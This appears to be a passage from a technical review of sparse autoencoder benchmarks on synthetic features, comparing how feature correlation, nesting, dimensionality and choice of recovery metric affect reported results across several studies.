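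- **Correlation.** Stronger correlation slightly raised the explained variance for most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, with mixed effects on the atoms.
- **Hierarchy.** Trees with up to seven levels instead of four gave the same ranking of SAE types. There was no version without a hierarchy, so its separate effect is unknown.
- **Magnitudes.** More variation in the strength of active features improved the atoms but lowered F1, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. The better atoms are what one would expect if varied values make absorption less profitable.

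The small effect of correlation was measured only with weakly correlated features. The generator chooses which features fire by thresholding correlated Gaussian variables, and its formulas imply a typical correlation of only about 0.05 between two of these variables. A safeguard keeps this below about 0.08 even at the strongest setting. If two features each fire on 0.5 per cent of samples, a correlation of 0.05 between their Gaussian variables makes them co-fire about 1.5 times as often as chance. Nava and Wyart reported a ratio of 1.8 for words one step apart in WordNet, and the ratio is probably far higher for some features in language models.

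### Separating dimensions from dependence

For a known random dictionary, the number of dimensions needed for stable recovery grows in proportion to k ln(K/k). Dividing this quantity by d gives a rough measure of how crowded each experiment was:

| Experiment | d | K | Mean k | k ln(K/k) / d | Dependence | Latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 50 | 2 | Below 1 | Not meaningful | Weak correlation | 2 | Both atoms |
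| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 1.01 | None | 3,200 | 99.9% of atoms with TopK, 0.1% with BatchTopK |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072–12,288 | 60 | 0.31–0.42 | None | Same as K | Near-perfect with ℓ1 minimisation, mean cosine 0.18–0.98 with TopK |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4–8 | 0.27–0.43 | 0–100% of pairs nested | 128–512 | At most 5% of atoms on average |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.27 | Hierarchy and weak correlation | 4,096 | Mean cosine 0.56–0.79 |

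The ratio does not predict the results. The most crowded experiment includes a nearly complete recovery, while some of the least crowded ones failed. If any method succeeds, the data were sufficient. This is stronger evidence than the ratio because the constant in front of k ln(K/k) is unknown.

No method has yet succeeded on Plascencia's data, so 64 dimensions could be too few. This is unlikely, because the ratio is about the same as in Choi and colleagues' hardest setting. Running Choi and colleagues' method on Plascencia's data would help settle the question, especially without nesting, where nothing in the theory prevents recovery.

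Interference in the encoder is not enough to explain this either. With eight active features in 64 dimensions, an encoder that used the true atoms would give roughly eight inactive features inner products above 1, the smallest value an active feature can have. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, more than 50 inactive features would exceed 1, which is a typical value for an active feature there, yet TopK still found the atoms.

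A better solver does not always help. ℓ1 minimisation worked best when the features were independent and each had its own latent, while matching pursuit did poorly on hierarchical features with too few latents. These tests differed in the solver, the number of latents and whether the features were independent, so they do not show which difference matters.

No experiment has yet isolated the effect of dependence between features. Such an experiment would have thousands of features, one latent for each, a training method that works when the features are independent, and strong correlations without nesting. One could then add nesting while keeping every firing rate fixed.

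### How the matching metric changes the score

These experiments also differ in how they measure recovery. A mean cosine after one-to-one matching gives partial credit to every pair, while a threshold gives no credit below a cut-off, which was 0.8 for Korznikov and colleagues and 0.95 for Plascencia. F1 measures whether the latent fires on the right samples and ignores the atom's exact direction once it has been matched.

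The nested pair with c = 0.2 shows how much this matters. Suppose one SAE has two latents and has fully absorbed the parent into the child's atom, while another has a single hedged latent. Neither has found both true atoms, but their scores are:

| Metric | Two latents, absorbed | One latent, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, one-to-one matching | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mean best cosine for each true atom | 0.85 | 0.60 |
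| Share of true atoms above 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean F1 of the latents | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The hedged SAE scores best under one-to-one matching because the average includes only as many pairs as there are latents, so the missing child does not lower the score. Averaging over the true atoms reverses the order. The hedged latent gets a perfect F1 score because it fires exactly when the parent does, even though its direction is wrong.

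Results on *SynthSAEBench* show a similar reversal. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used one-to-one matching, but last of four types when Korznikov and colleagues used the mean best cosine. On that second metric, they scored 0.31 to 0.38, while TopK scored 0.64 to 0.83. The two teams also trained their SAEs differently, so the choice of metric may not fully explain the reversal.

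Even within one set of SAEs, the choice of metric affects which sparsity looks best. Chanin found that the mean cosine stayed high as more latents became active, while F1 peaked and then fell for most types of SAE. An SAE chosen for its atoms may therefore be poor at detecting when features are active.

Researchers need indirect measures when the true features are unknown, but these can be even less informative. For almost all of the 35 SAEs, a probe using 16 latents could detect individual features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the mean cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common test measures how well removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier. When Chanin applied this test to an ideal SAE with the true atoms and codes of the 4,096 most frequent features, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.
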